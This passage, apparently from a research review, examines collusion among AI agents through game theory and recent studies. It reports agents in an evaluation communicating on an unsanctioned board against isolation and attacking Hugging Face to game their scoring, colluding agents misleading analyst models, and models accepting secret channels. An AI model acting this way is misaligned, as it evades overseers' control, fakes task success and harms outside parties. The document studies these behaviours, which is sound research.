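If the supplier secretly writes the refiner's reports as well, there is no partner to break a promise. It reports the purity honestly, overstates the quantity by the full 0.1, and gets exactly what it wants. A single actor behind several names is the extreme case of a coalition, with one set of interests and perfect coordination. (Bidders who use false names cause similar trouble in auctions.)

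In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. The operation tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A reader who took seven agreeing reporters for independent sources, each right 70% of the time, could justify 99.7% confidence in their claim, but these seven were one source with a motive to lie.

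Proof that each account belongs to a different person would limit how many accounts one actor could use. It would also restore the chance that a partner breaks its promise, and that chance protects the factory in the example with two figures. It would not make the evidence independent, because three people who have read the same post count as one source. It also would not guarantee that their interests differ, since all three could work for the same firm.

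Proof that the evidence is separate has the opposite effect. One inspector might publish three tests of separately drawn samples, each 70% reliable, and let the buyer verify that none were left out. If the three tests agree, they justify 93% confidence even though they all come from one party. But separate evidence would not help the factory with its suppliers, who all know the same fact and differ only in what they want.

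Identity is also hard to prove in practice. In the policy article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues favour stronger proof of where messages come from but list several obstacles. Millions of people online have no identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may also need to stay anonymous. They suggest letting people post anonymously after verification, with periodic checks to catch hijacked accounts.

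### Misleading an agent with true fragments

A coalition can mislead a listener with only true messages by choosing which truths the listener sees. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines such a selection as a set of evidence in which each item is consistent with the facts but the whole makes a false explanation seem more likely than the true one. The prosecutor in the previous section did something similar but told the judge how the investigation worked, whereas this listener does not know that anyone has selected the evidence.

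Hu and colleagues built their test from tweets about six news events of 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. They separated about 5,000 true or uncontested tweets from a set of false or unverified rumours. For each rumour, a team of colluding agents tried to make it believable by posting from several accounts, using only material from the true or uncontested tweets. Five copies of an analyst model then read the feed separately. Each analyst was told to be neutral and drew its own conclusion before the experimenters asked whether it believed the rumour.

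Across 14 models, the analysts accepted the rumour on average 74.4% of the time for proprietary models and 70.6% for models with downloadable weights. Rates ranged from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest Claude model tested. Hu and colleagues emphasise that models trained for step-by-step reasoning were more susceptible than comparable ordinary ones. This holds for the small open models, with rates of 79.2% against 67.1% at 7 billion parameters. Among OpenAI's models, the more capable ones accepted the rumour less often, with 65.9% for GPT-4.1 and 85.5% for its smallest version. All of these models are well behind the current ones, so the averages are weak evidence of how today's strongest models would do.

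The most useful baseline, from the Charlie Hebdo rumours, had a single agent do the whole job of the colluding team, and the success rate fell from 77.0% to 26.8%. This is good evidence that a team of agents produces more misleading material than one agent does. However, Hu and colleagues did not vary whether the posts seemed to come from one account or several, so the result is not evidence that listeners believe several accounts more readily than one.

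The experiment also had no control group of analysts who read an ordinary, unselected feed. Some of the rumours are plausible, and a model might accept a plausible claim just because someone asks about it, so we can't tell how much of the 70-odd per cent the colluders caused.

Some of the "true" material is also doubtful. One target rumour was that 13 hostages were inside the café in the Sydney siege, and the colluders' draft, as printed, includes a count of 13 people. An analyst that accepts the rumour after reading this draft has been told something close to the falsehood, rather than having to infer it from innocent facts.

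Hu and colleagues then passed the analysts' conclusions to a further stage that decided whether to certify the rumour as fact. In one version the five analysts voted, and in another an AI judge read their reports along with the original posts. Both accepted the false claim more than 60% of the time, with the judge doing slightly better. The arithmetic of the three inspectors predicts the vote's failure, since five analysts who have read the same selected feed provide almost no more information than one, however carefully each reasons.

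Steering a group whose members can reply is harder than misleading one reader. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a shared task, such as allocating software jobs, and had some of them form a coalition to pursue a different goal. They compared each group's result with what it would have achieved if every agent had cooperated. The coalition's persuasion tactics and which agents could message each other both affected how far it could divert the group from the shared task. But agents often planned in their messages to collude and then did not act on the plan. The comparison also doesn't measure what agents believed, so it cannot distinguish those the coalition deceived from those that went along without being deceived.

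### From simulated feeds to real networks

Schroeder and colleagues expect coordinated AI agents to become a serious political threat. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common aim while varying what they write, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They worry most that the voices people hear will no longer be independent. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think, and a crowd's combined judgement is good only if its members judge separately. A swarm could pass itself off as many independent people. The article argues that these harms depend on how platforms are designed and run.

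It also reports an awkward precedent, Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to human operators being expensive and slow, limits that AI would remove.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a sceptical essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on political uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024, argues that the hard part of an influence operation is distribution, and that generative AI makes false content easier to produce but no easier to spread. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence from the same year and concluded that the predicted large effects of AI had not happened. Neither essay is specifically about swarms. Schroeder and colleagues would answer that swarm agents do their own distribution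 by joining communities, winning followers and endorsing one another's posts. The main dispute is whether they can do this at scale. *Lying with Truths* cannot help to settle it, because its analysts read whatever feed the experimenters gave them, so the colluders had an audience from the start. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they left out recommendation algorithms and the people who would normally argue back.

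Recent evidence from a real network suggests that distribution is possible, at least with human help. Researchers at Clemson University followed 11 invented stories about Ukraine's President Zelenskyy that a Russian campaign had spread through social-media influencers. Many of the stories contained a word not previously linked to him, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts that mentioned both. In the week after each story appeared, it made up about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X, according to an interview with the researchers (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). The count would include posts debunking a story, and it does not measure belief.

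The researchers think the campaign was meant to change what people talk about, not what they believe. Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the *Science* article, similarly describes the danger of swarms as a shift from persuasion to manipulating perceived social norms, in the press release *AI swarms could fake public consensus* (City St George's). If they are right, the lack of an effect on opinions in 2016 is less reassuring than it looks. The threat would also be harder to test, because a campaign could succeed without changing any votes or opinions.

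Results from AI listeners apply most directly to other AI listeners, which are now in use outside the laboratory. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false accusations from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network that copies its articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that language models will be trained on them. A model that treats each website as a separate source makes the same mistake as the buyer with three inspectors.

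Chatbots consistently pushed back against well-known election conspiracy theories in tests that Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center ran between February and August 2026. Rumours about breaking news are harder for a model to judge, because it has little else to compare them with. Few people are exposed in this way so far. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about that year's election.

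## When cooperation between agents is collusion

A coalition can do harm without misleading anyone. Two agents can openly agree to favour each other, and a third will lose business even if it knows what they are doing. Hammond and colleagues call cooperation collusion when it is undesirable, but that definition doesn't specify who decides what is desirable. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that the word means nothing more than that. Researchers who want to measure collusion need a more precise definition.

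### Who gains and who loses

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, define collusion by comparing payoffs under two joint policies. A joint policy is a list of policies, one for each agent. Let Uⁱ(π) be the total payoff that agent i can expect under the joint policy π. Another joint policy, π′, is *weakly collusive* relative to π if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, nobody is both, and

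- Uⁱ(π′) > Uⁱ(π) for every colluder i
- Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π) for every victim i.

It is *strongly collusive* if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, sell repairs on a platform that ranks them partly by how they rate one another's work. With honest ratings, each earns $10 a week. If A or B inflates the other's rating, it loses $1 because customers trust it less, the other gains $3 of business, and C loses $4. C always rates honestly. The weekly profits of A, B and C, in that order, are:

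| | B rates honestly | B inflates |
|---|---|---|
| **A rates honestly** | 10, 10, 10 | 13, 9, 6 |
| **A inflates** | 9, 13, 6 | 12, 12, 2 |

If A and B both inflate their ratings, each gains $2 compared with honest ratings and C loses $8, so inflating together is weakly collusive. It is not strongly collusive, because either could earn $13 by rating honestly while the other inflates.

Suppose A and B deal with each other regularly and would each retaliate against a partner that accepted an inflated rating without returning it. If retaliation costs the cheat $2, cheating brings $11 instead of $13, which is less than the $12 each gets when both inflate. Both inflating is then an equilibrium. Honest ratings are still an equilibrium, since inflating alone brings only $9. The arrangement is now strongly collusive and will last until someone changes the rules or payoffs.

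Foxabbott and colleagues also discuss ways to change a game to reduce collusion, and report theoretical and experimental evidence that three of them work. In the repair example, the platform could give ratings less weight, so that an inflated rating brought in only $1 and A and B broke even. If it had many sellers, it could also hide who gave which rating. Neither A nor B could then easily tell whether the other was still colluding, so the threat of retaliation would do little to stop either from defecting.

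The definition doesn't require intention or secrecy, since the victim's loss is the same either way. It therefore covers a lot of conduct that few people would object to. If A and B share a van, cut their prices and win customers from C, their payoffs rise and C's falls, just as when they inflate ratings. In the LessWrong essay's example from AI safety, an untrusted agent tries to break into a data centre, a monitoring agent catches it, and a human shuts it down. By this definition, the monitor and the human have colluded against the untrusted agent, because they cooperated at its expense.

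One way to narrow the definition is to specify in advance whose losses count. For repeated games such as pricing, *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) requires that the colluders do better, and a third party worse, than in the equilibrium of the one-off game. Whoever applies this definition still has to choose the third party. If they choose the customers, sharing a van to cut prices no longer counts as collusion.

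### What the agents did

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) object that Foxabbott and colleagues' definition requires known payoffs, while a language model may not have consistent preferences. They are also concerned with harm as judged by the platform's operator or another outside party, whatever the agents themselves value. They add that strong collusion also assumes the agents are strategic enough to play an equilibrium.

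They also object to assigning agents fixed roles, since an agent can be a colluder at one moment and a victim at another. Suppose A and B inflate each other's ratings in the first week, then A drops B and does the same with C in the second. Over the two weeks, A earns $24 while B and C earn $14 each, compared with $20 each under honest ratings. The definition requires at least two colluders who gain, and only A has gained overall, so it finds no collusion over the two weeks, even though a pair colluded in each week.

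Finally, the definition does not require communication. If A and B each took a training course without knowing that the other had, and both won customers from C, the payoffs would again look collusive. Rose and colleagues would call this coordination at most.

Their own definition starts with an outside party that sorts actions into harmful and acceptable ones. A group of two or more agents colludes if:

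1. its members have all communicated, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions;
2. they all take the harmful action;
3. they would not have done so without the communication.

Rose and colleagues then drop the third condition, because checking it requires rerunning the agents with messages removed, which is often impossible. Their working definition requires only that communication and harmful actions occur together.

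This definition is practical for building a detector, but it counts two agents as colluding if they discuss a delivery schedule and then overcharge the same customer, each for its own reasons. It also leaves out a lookout that passes on information but takes no harmful action itself. The operator also has to know which actions are harmful, and in a market this can depend on what everyone else does. One seller asking $96 for a lot of metal does little damage if its rivals ask $90, but buyers have no cheaper alternative if all the sellers ask $96.

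### What the group loses

Shared tasks offer another way to measure collusion, because a designer can score each result for the whole group. Nakamura and colleagues do this in their COLOSSEUM audit. Their agents allocate software jobs, move patients and supplies around hospitals, or schedule meetings, and a formula scores every possible combination of choices. The group's *regret* is the difference between the best possible score and the actual one. A coalition is collusive if its choices lower the group's score by at least a stated amount. Even well-meaning agents rarely find the best solution, so in practice the audit compares each group with a similar one that has no coalition.

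In the repair example, total profit is $30 with honest ratings and $26 when A and B both inflate, so the regret is $4. But if each inflated rating cost C $2 instead of $4, the total would stay at $30 and the regret would be zero, even though C had lost $4 to A and B.

The same thing happened in the simulated hospitals, where Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to pursue their own reward and gave them a member that controlled shared supplies. The coalition usually did better than the other agents, but the whole group's regret was no worse than without a coalition. It stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result.

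To catch such cases, the audit also calculates each agent's own regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. The *coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's. This measure also misses some losses. In the repair example, C has no better choice, so its regret is zero however much it loses.

The main experiment covered 19 models. Two agents with ordinary cooperative instructions received a private channel that the others could not see. In a second version, the experimenters also told the pair to maximise its joint reward. A separate language model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. Nakamura and colleagues compared both versions with groups that had only a public channel:

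| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained more advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without prompting when they have a secret channel. The increase in 11 models' results is weak evidence for this. If the channel made no difference and each model's result was equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. They also acknowledge that a private channel gives two agents more room to communicate, apart from its secrecy. In their printed example of an unprompted message, one agent suggests to another, as a good colleague would, that they avoid duplicating each other's work.

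The correlation between how collusive a model's messages looked and how much its pairs gained was slightly negative in both versions (−0.24 and −0.14), though with 19 models this is hard to distinguish from no relationship. More collusive messages did not go with larger gains partly because of the gap between plans and actions noted in the previous section, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They suggest that agents planning to collude may coordinate badly, have no suitable action available, or run into safeguards.

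Other results from the audit support the first two explanations. In the hospitals, coalitions of department agents, which control little, did worse for themselves than coalitions with access to the supplies. In the software setting, colluders tried to steer other agents by claiming authority or trading favours. Both tactics sometimes raised the colluders' own regret to more than two and a half times its level without persuasion, because the colluders all went for the same attractive job. An auditor who reads only the messages would therefore overestimate the harm, but the messages can reveal a plan that the results alone would not show and that more capable agents might carry out.

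### Accepting the means to collude

Nakamura and colleagues gave their agents a secret channel without asking whether they wanted one. In the study by Zeng and Rudzicz described in the previous section, agents could turn down the secret channel or hints. Those that accepted had to choose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Of the twelve models, only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the offers labelled unfair.

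Both accepted much more often when Zeng and Rudzicz offered the same private access in neutral words. Four newer models showed a similar pattern, although some of them also accepted unfair offers:

| Acceptance rate | Channel, "unfair" | Hints, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
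| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an offer labelled unfair would not necessarily refuse the capability itself. A real accomplice would have no reason to use the label. Still, an agent that isn't told a private channel is unfair might reasonably take it for an ordinary part of the game, so accepting the neutral offer is weaker evidence of a willingness to collude than accepting the unfair one. The offer appeared to come from the game's designer, but removing this detail hardly changed the acceptance rates of most of the original models. Explicit ethical concerns had a much larger effect, reducing acceptance to between 0% and 16% among the eight larger models.

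Many alliances also failed to form because the partner had to agree. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the unfair hints every time, but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner at least 95% of the time. Claude refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance. A group's tendency to collude therefore depends on which models are in it as well as on how willing each one is.

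Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models play both games to see who lost. In Liar's Bar, the bluffing game, allies with a secret channel challenged 31% of the time, compared with 98% without any tool. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game, while the other two players' average fell from 3.9 to 3.1. Zeng and Rudzicz count this as weak collusion, which requires only that the victims lose something. They do not test for strong collusion because language-model agents need not play equilibrium strategies. The victims lost less than a point each on average, and most of the allies' gain did not come from those losses, since the rules also award points for things like getting rid of all one's cards unchallenged.

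Outsiders fared worse in the second game, Cleanup. Four agents collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river, and an agent can freeze a neighbour for five turns. Once two agents had formed an alliance, the other two almost stopped cleaning and freezing, and their total scores levelled off while the allies' kept rising. Equality, measured so that 1 means equal scores, fell from 0.94 without tools to 0.67 with the secret channel and 0.79 with the hints.

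### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents cooperated outside any experiment on collusion. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them began communicating on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

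These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. They found that many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed but wanted a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

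Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. Others looked for recruits with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. Several of the agents that agreed crashed or ended their own runs.

Most people would call this collusion, but it doesn't clearly fit the payoff definition. Hugging Face was not a player in the evaluation, so one would have to add it as a victim. Every colluder would also have to gain. If an agent's payoff is passing its own task, the agents that gave up their chance of passing lost by cooperating, and those with no chance gained nothing from the sacrifice. Many others stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because of an outside process, and may never have benefited. One could instead define each agent's payoff as the group's success, but that would be choosing the payoffs to fit the conduct.

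Rose and colleagues use the incident to argue for their own definition, which fits easily because the agents communicated and outside parties judged the attack harmful. The definition also separates the roughly 700 attackers from the 500 or so agents that used the board but did not attack. But their claim that the collusion left no agent worse off goes too far, since some of the volunteers may still have had a chance of passing.

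Measuring regret would require a score for how well the whole group did what OpenAI wanted. The agents had separate tasks, and there was no formula for weighing the value of a sound evaluation against the harm to an outside company.

Secrecy also fails to distinguish collusion from other cooperation. In the discussion of the LessWrong essay, one reader defines collusion as a secret agreement. Someone replies that, according to Wijk and colleagues' report, the agents rarely seemed to be trying to avoid detection by people, yet commentators still call their conduct collusion. Friends planning a surprise party, by contrast, are secretive but not colluding. Another reader suggests social disapproval as the test. This fits both cases, but it gives an auditor nothing to measure and largely concedes the essay's point.

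### Whether self-interest explains it

Economic models usually explain collusion by self-interest. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) lists conditions that help self-interested agents sustain it: a fairly small group that meets repeatedly and can observe its members, high stakes with clear mutual gains, barriers that keep newcomers out, and the ability to detect and punish members who cheat. The message board matches this list poorly. It had about 1,200 participants, newcomers joined within hours of finding it, and an agent could read the shared findings without contributing.

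The volunteers are the hardest to explain. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its own task, and taking part in an experiment would eliminate that chance but raise the chances of 500 others by 0.1 percentage points each. A purely self-interested agent would refuse. But the others would together gain half a pass on average, ten times what the volunteer gives up, so an agent that values another's success at a little over a tenth of its own should agree. If its own task is already hopeless, it has no selfish reason to agree or refuse, and the slightest regard for the others is enough. The recruiters' preference for agents with little to lose is consistent with this.

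Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers" and believed the research would be broadly useful. However, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable.

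Such an inclination may come from training. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, but the investigators did not look into this further. The LessWrong essay argues that training agents together on coding tasks too large for any one of them will naturally make them care about the group. This is plausible, but the incident does not test it.

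Some of the apparent altruism may have been obedience. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents trained to follow instructions may have treated these messages as instructions.

Counting the agents as 700 separate players may also be misleading. About 95% of them ran on a single internal research model and so had largely the same policy. If that shared policy is treated as the player, sacrificing one copy to help the rest could make sense. But the copies did not behave like a single agent, because they had different tasks and information, and their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

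An experiment can separate some of these explanations by removing the reward. In one part of *Sticky Collusion*, two agents check code and then accept or reject each other's work, with a reward that usually favors accepting. The experimenters later stop the reward or replace one agent with a copy that has no memory of the arrangement. New agents reject by default, so any continued acceptance comes from the pair's history, not the current reward.

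The answer affects how to deter collusion. In the repair example, a $3 fine for each inflated rating would reduce A's and B's profits from $12 to $9, less than they earn by being honest, so two self-interested agents would stop. An agent willing to fail its own task for the group might accept the fine if its actions benefited the others enough.

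## Agreements that hold when groups can defect together

When the sellers in the repair example deal with each other only once, honest ratings are a Nash equilibrium, yet A and B would both earn more by inflating each other's ratings. A Nash equilibrium rules out only gains a player can make by acting alone. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives a starker example in which each of several players chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. A player who switches to 1 alone loses its payoff, so everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium. But any two players who switch together double their payoffs, and with ten players the total falls from 10 to 4.

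### Which coalitions can upset an agreement

In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter standard, the *strong Nash equilibrium*, in which no coalition of any size can benefit all its members by changing their strategies while everyone else's stay the same. Everyone choosing 0 fails this test, but two players choosing 1 while the others choose 0 passes it, because the pair already have the highest possible payoff and the others gain nothing by switching to 1. An outcome can therefore resist every coalition even if a coalition produced it.

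Many games have no strong Nash equilibrium. In the one-off repair example, honest ratings fail because A and B both gain by inflating together, and every other combination fails because one of them could gain by changing alone. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use a game with the same structure to argue that Aumann's standard is too strong. A and B's plan to inflate is a poor reason to reject honest ratings, because each of them would do better by abandoning the plan and rating honestly.

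*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) studies players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. A *coalition-proof equilibrium* has to withstand only self-enforcing deviations. A coalition's deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition could gain by a further self-enforcing deviation, and any deviation by a single player counts as self-enforcing. Honest ratings pass this test in the one-off game but fail it once A and B can retaliate, because their plan to inflate is then self-enforcing. In Halpern's game, everyone choosing 0 fails even this weaker test, since a member of the deviating pair who went back to 0 would get nothing.

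Even coalition-proof equilibria may not exist. In another of Moreno and Wooders's games, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3. Otherwise, each loses a penny to player 3. If everyone chooses at random, players 1 and 2 each lose half a penny on average. They could break even by both choosing heads, but player 3 would then choose tails. The game has no coalition-proof equilibrium if players must randomise separately. If players 1 and 2 secretly toss one coin and both play the result, player 3 cannot predict their choice and no group can do better. Moreno and Wooders therefore allow players to coordinate their random choices, although some games still have no coalition-proof equilibrium.

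Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), limited the size of the coalition instead. An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if it withstands every coalition of up to k players, so a Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient. They also required that not even one member of the coalition gain. In symbols, the strategies s* are k-resilient if, for every coalition C of at most k players, every joint alternative s_C and every member i of C,

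uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(s_C, s*_−C),

where s*_−C stands for what everyone outside the coalition does. If A alone inflates B's rating, A loses $1 and B gains $3. Aumann's standard ignores this deviation because A loses, but an owner running both agents would be $2 better off. B might also bribe or threaten A, or an attacker might have hijacked both.

Coalition members can also pool what they know. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) describes a game in which a player gets 1 for passing, 5 for correctly guessing whether another player's private number is 0 or 1, and −5 for guessing wrong. A player who doesn't know the number gets 0 on average by guessing, so passing is better. If the player who knows the number joins the coalition and shares it, the guesser gets 5. An agreement to pass can therefore hold against a coalition whose members can't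 communicate, but can fail if the same members are able to talk.

### Players who act unexpectedly

Resilience protects an agreement only against players who deviate for gain. In another of Halpern's examples, a group of agents is bargaining, and each gets 2 if all of them stay at the table. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is k-resilient for every k, because no coalition can gain by leaving. But if a single agent leaves for any reason, such as a crash, all the others get 0.

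Such behaviour may also be deliberate. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared nothing, as self-interest would predict, but the top 1% of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses. Halpern suggests that the people running those hosts may have enjoyed supplying everyone else. The agents that gave up their own chance of passing during the attack on Hugging Face are a more recent example. A hidden saboteur would also act this way deliberately, but to cause harm.

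Abraham and colleagues call a set of strategies *t-immune* if no group of up to t players can make any other player worse off, whatever they do. Resilience, by contrast, concerns whether players gain by breaking the agreement. Everyone staying at the bargaining table is not even 1-immune, because one player can hurt the others by leaving. If two agents could claim an overlooked discount without hurting anyone else, an agreement not to claim it might be immune but would not be 2-resilient.

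A *(k, t)-robust* equilibrium combines the two properties. It is t-immune, and no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, whatever t unpredictable players outside the coalition do. A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust. For larger k or t, many games have no robust equilibrium.

### Replacing a trusted mediator

Robust agreements are often easier to reach with a *mediator*, a trusted party that collects private reports and recommends actions. Suppose a general has to send an order to attack or retreat to soldiers who may include traitors. The general can give the order to a mediator, which passes the same order to everyone. Without a mediator, the soldiers have to compare messages. If there are only two, a loyal soldier may hear "attack" from the general while the other soldier reports that the order was to retreat. The loyal soldier cannot tell which of them is the traitor. Reaching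 agreement without a mediator in this situation is the Byzantine agreement problem. When traitors can lie freely, it has a solution only if they make up less than a third of the group, as Halpern (2008) explains in *Computer Science and Game Theory*.

Agents can often do a mediator's work themselves by secret sharing, which splits a number so that only a large enough group can recover it. Suppose an agent's private number is 7. It chooses a random slope, say 3, and computes 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The results, 10, 13, 16 and 19, are the shares, and each of four agents gets one. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the 7 at x = 0, but one share alone does not. Real protocols use a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the number. If one agent later reports a false share, the other three shares still fall on one line, and no other line passes through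 three of the four points, so the group can identify the false share. With only three agents and one liar, every pair of points fits some line, and the group cannot tell which share is false.

Agents can also calculate with shares without revealing the underlying numbers. If each agent splits its number in this way, and everyone adds up the shares they hold, the sums are shares of the total. Multiplication requires extra messages. Addition and multiplication are enough for any calculation the mediator would make. At the end, each agent collects the shares of its own recommendation and learns nothing else.

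Counting the shares needed to recover a secret explains the most general bound on the number of agents, n > 3k + 3t. If k + t agents may be dishonest, recovery must take at least k + t + 1 shares, or those agents could read the secret by themselves. Correcting up to k + t false shares takes another 2(k + t) shares, so the group needs at least 3(k + t) + 1 agents.

Smaller groups can use threats. An agent that wants to be the only one to learn a result might collect everyone else's final shares and withhold its own. Abraham and colleagues address this by hiding which round is final. In each round, the shares reveal the real result with probability α and a dummy otherwise, and nobody knows which until all the shares are in. If anyone withholds a share, the others stop for good. Suppose an agent values the result at 1 if everyone learns it, at 4 if only it does, and at 0 if nobody does. Withholding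 a share is worth 4α on average, compared with 1 for cooperating, so the agent gains nothing by withholding if α is at most ¼. At α = ¼, the protocol takes about four rounds.

Stopping for good is a *punishment strategy*, which leaves every player worse off than the agreement would, even if up to k + t players refuse to join in. The designer needs to know the agents' payoffs to choose α. If being the only one to learn the result were worth 10 instead of 4, α could be no more than 1/10.

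### Ten agents

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern give bounds for several sets of conditions. An approximate guarantee means that deviating can still pay, but only by an amount that the designer can make as small as desired. For ten agents, the bounds work out as follows:

| Conditions | Agents needed | k = 1, t = 2 | k = 2, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of those below | n > 3k + 3t | 10 > 9, holds | 10 < 12, fails |
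| Punishment strategy and known payoffs | n > 2k + 3t | 10 > 8, holds | 10 = 10, fails |
| Broadcast to all agents (approximate) | n > 2k + 2t | 10 > 6, holds | 10 > 8, holds |
| Cryptography (approximate) | n > k + 3t | 10 > 7, holds | 10 > 8, holds |
| Cryptography and a trusted key directory (approximate) | n > k + t | 10 > 3, holds | 10 > 4, holds |

In a group of ten with one self-interested deviator and two unpredictable agents, the agents can replace a mediator in a fixed number of rounds without knowing anyone's payoffs. If the self-interested coalition grows to two, that guarantee fails. The guarantee that relies on punishment also fails, because it would need at least eleven agents. The approximate guarantees still hold, although the one that relies on cryptography requires that no agent have enough computing power to break the codes.

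Tolerating an unpredictable agent requires more agents in total than tolerating a self-interested one, because threats do not reliably deter unpredictable agents. If three of the four suspect agents were self-interested and only one unpredictable, punishment would require n > 9, so ten agents would be enough. A trusted key directory helps because it lets agents verify signatures, so a treacherous soldier can't misreport an order the general has signed. The 2006 paper gave n > k + 2t as the bound for cryptography with punishment, but Abraham and colleagues later proved that n > k + 3t is necessary without such a directory.

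"Fails" in the table means that the agents cannot replace the mediator in some games, though they may be able to in others. "Holds" means that they can reproduce any robust agreement a mediator could have arranged, but replacing the mediator does not make a fragile agreement robust. For example, if a mediator recommended 0 to everyone in Halpern's first game, any two players could gain by both choosing 1, and they still could if the players exchanged messages instead of using a mediator.

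### How realistic the assumptions are

All of these bounds hold only for coalitions up to a certain size. Abraham and colleagues consider this limit reasonable because large coalitions are hard to coordinate. That may be true of people, but language-model agents can exchange plans quickly and with little effort. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. For a group of 1,200, the most general bound covers at most 399 deviators. The bound with a key directory would cover 700, but only if the designer had expected a coalition that large.

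The table also assumes that messages arrive in orderly rounds. Over a network, an agent that has received no reply can't tell whether the other agent is refusing to answer or just slow. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in this case, n > 4k + 4t is enough for an exact guarantee and n > 3k + 3t for an approximate one. Ten agents with k = 1 and t = 2 would keep only the approximate guarantee, and with k = 2 and t = 2 they would lose both.

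Punishments may also hurt the agents that carry them out. If A threatens to destroy the world unless B hands over a dollar, B's paying is part of a Nash equilibrium, but B has little reason to believe the threat. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) considers agreements that do not depend on such empty threats. It proves that n agents can reproduce these agreements without a mediator, despite coalitions of up to k agents, if n > 3k, or n > 4k when messages can be delayed. Ten agents could therefore withstand coalitions of three, or of two with delays. These results do not allow for any unpredictable players.

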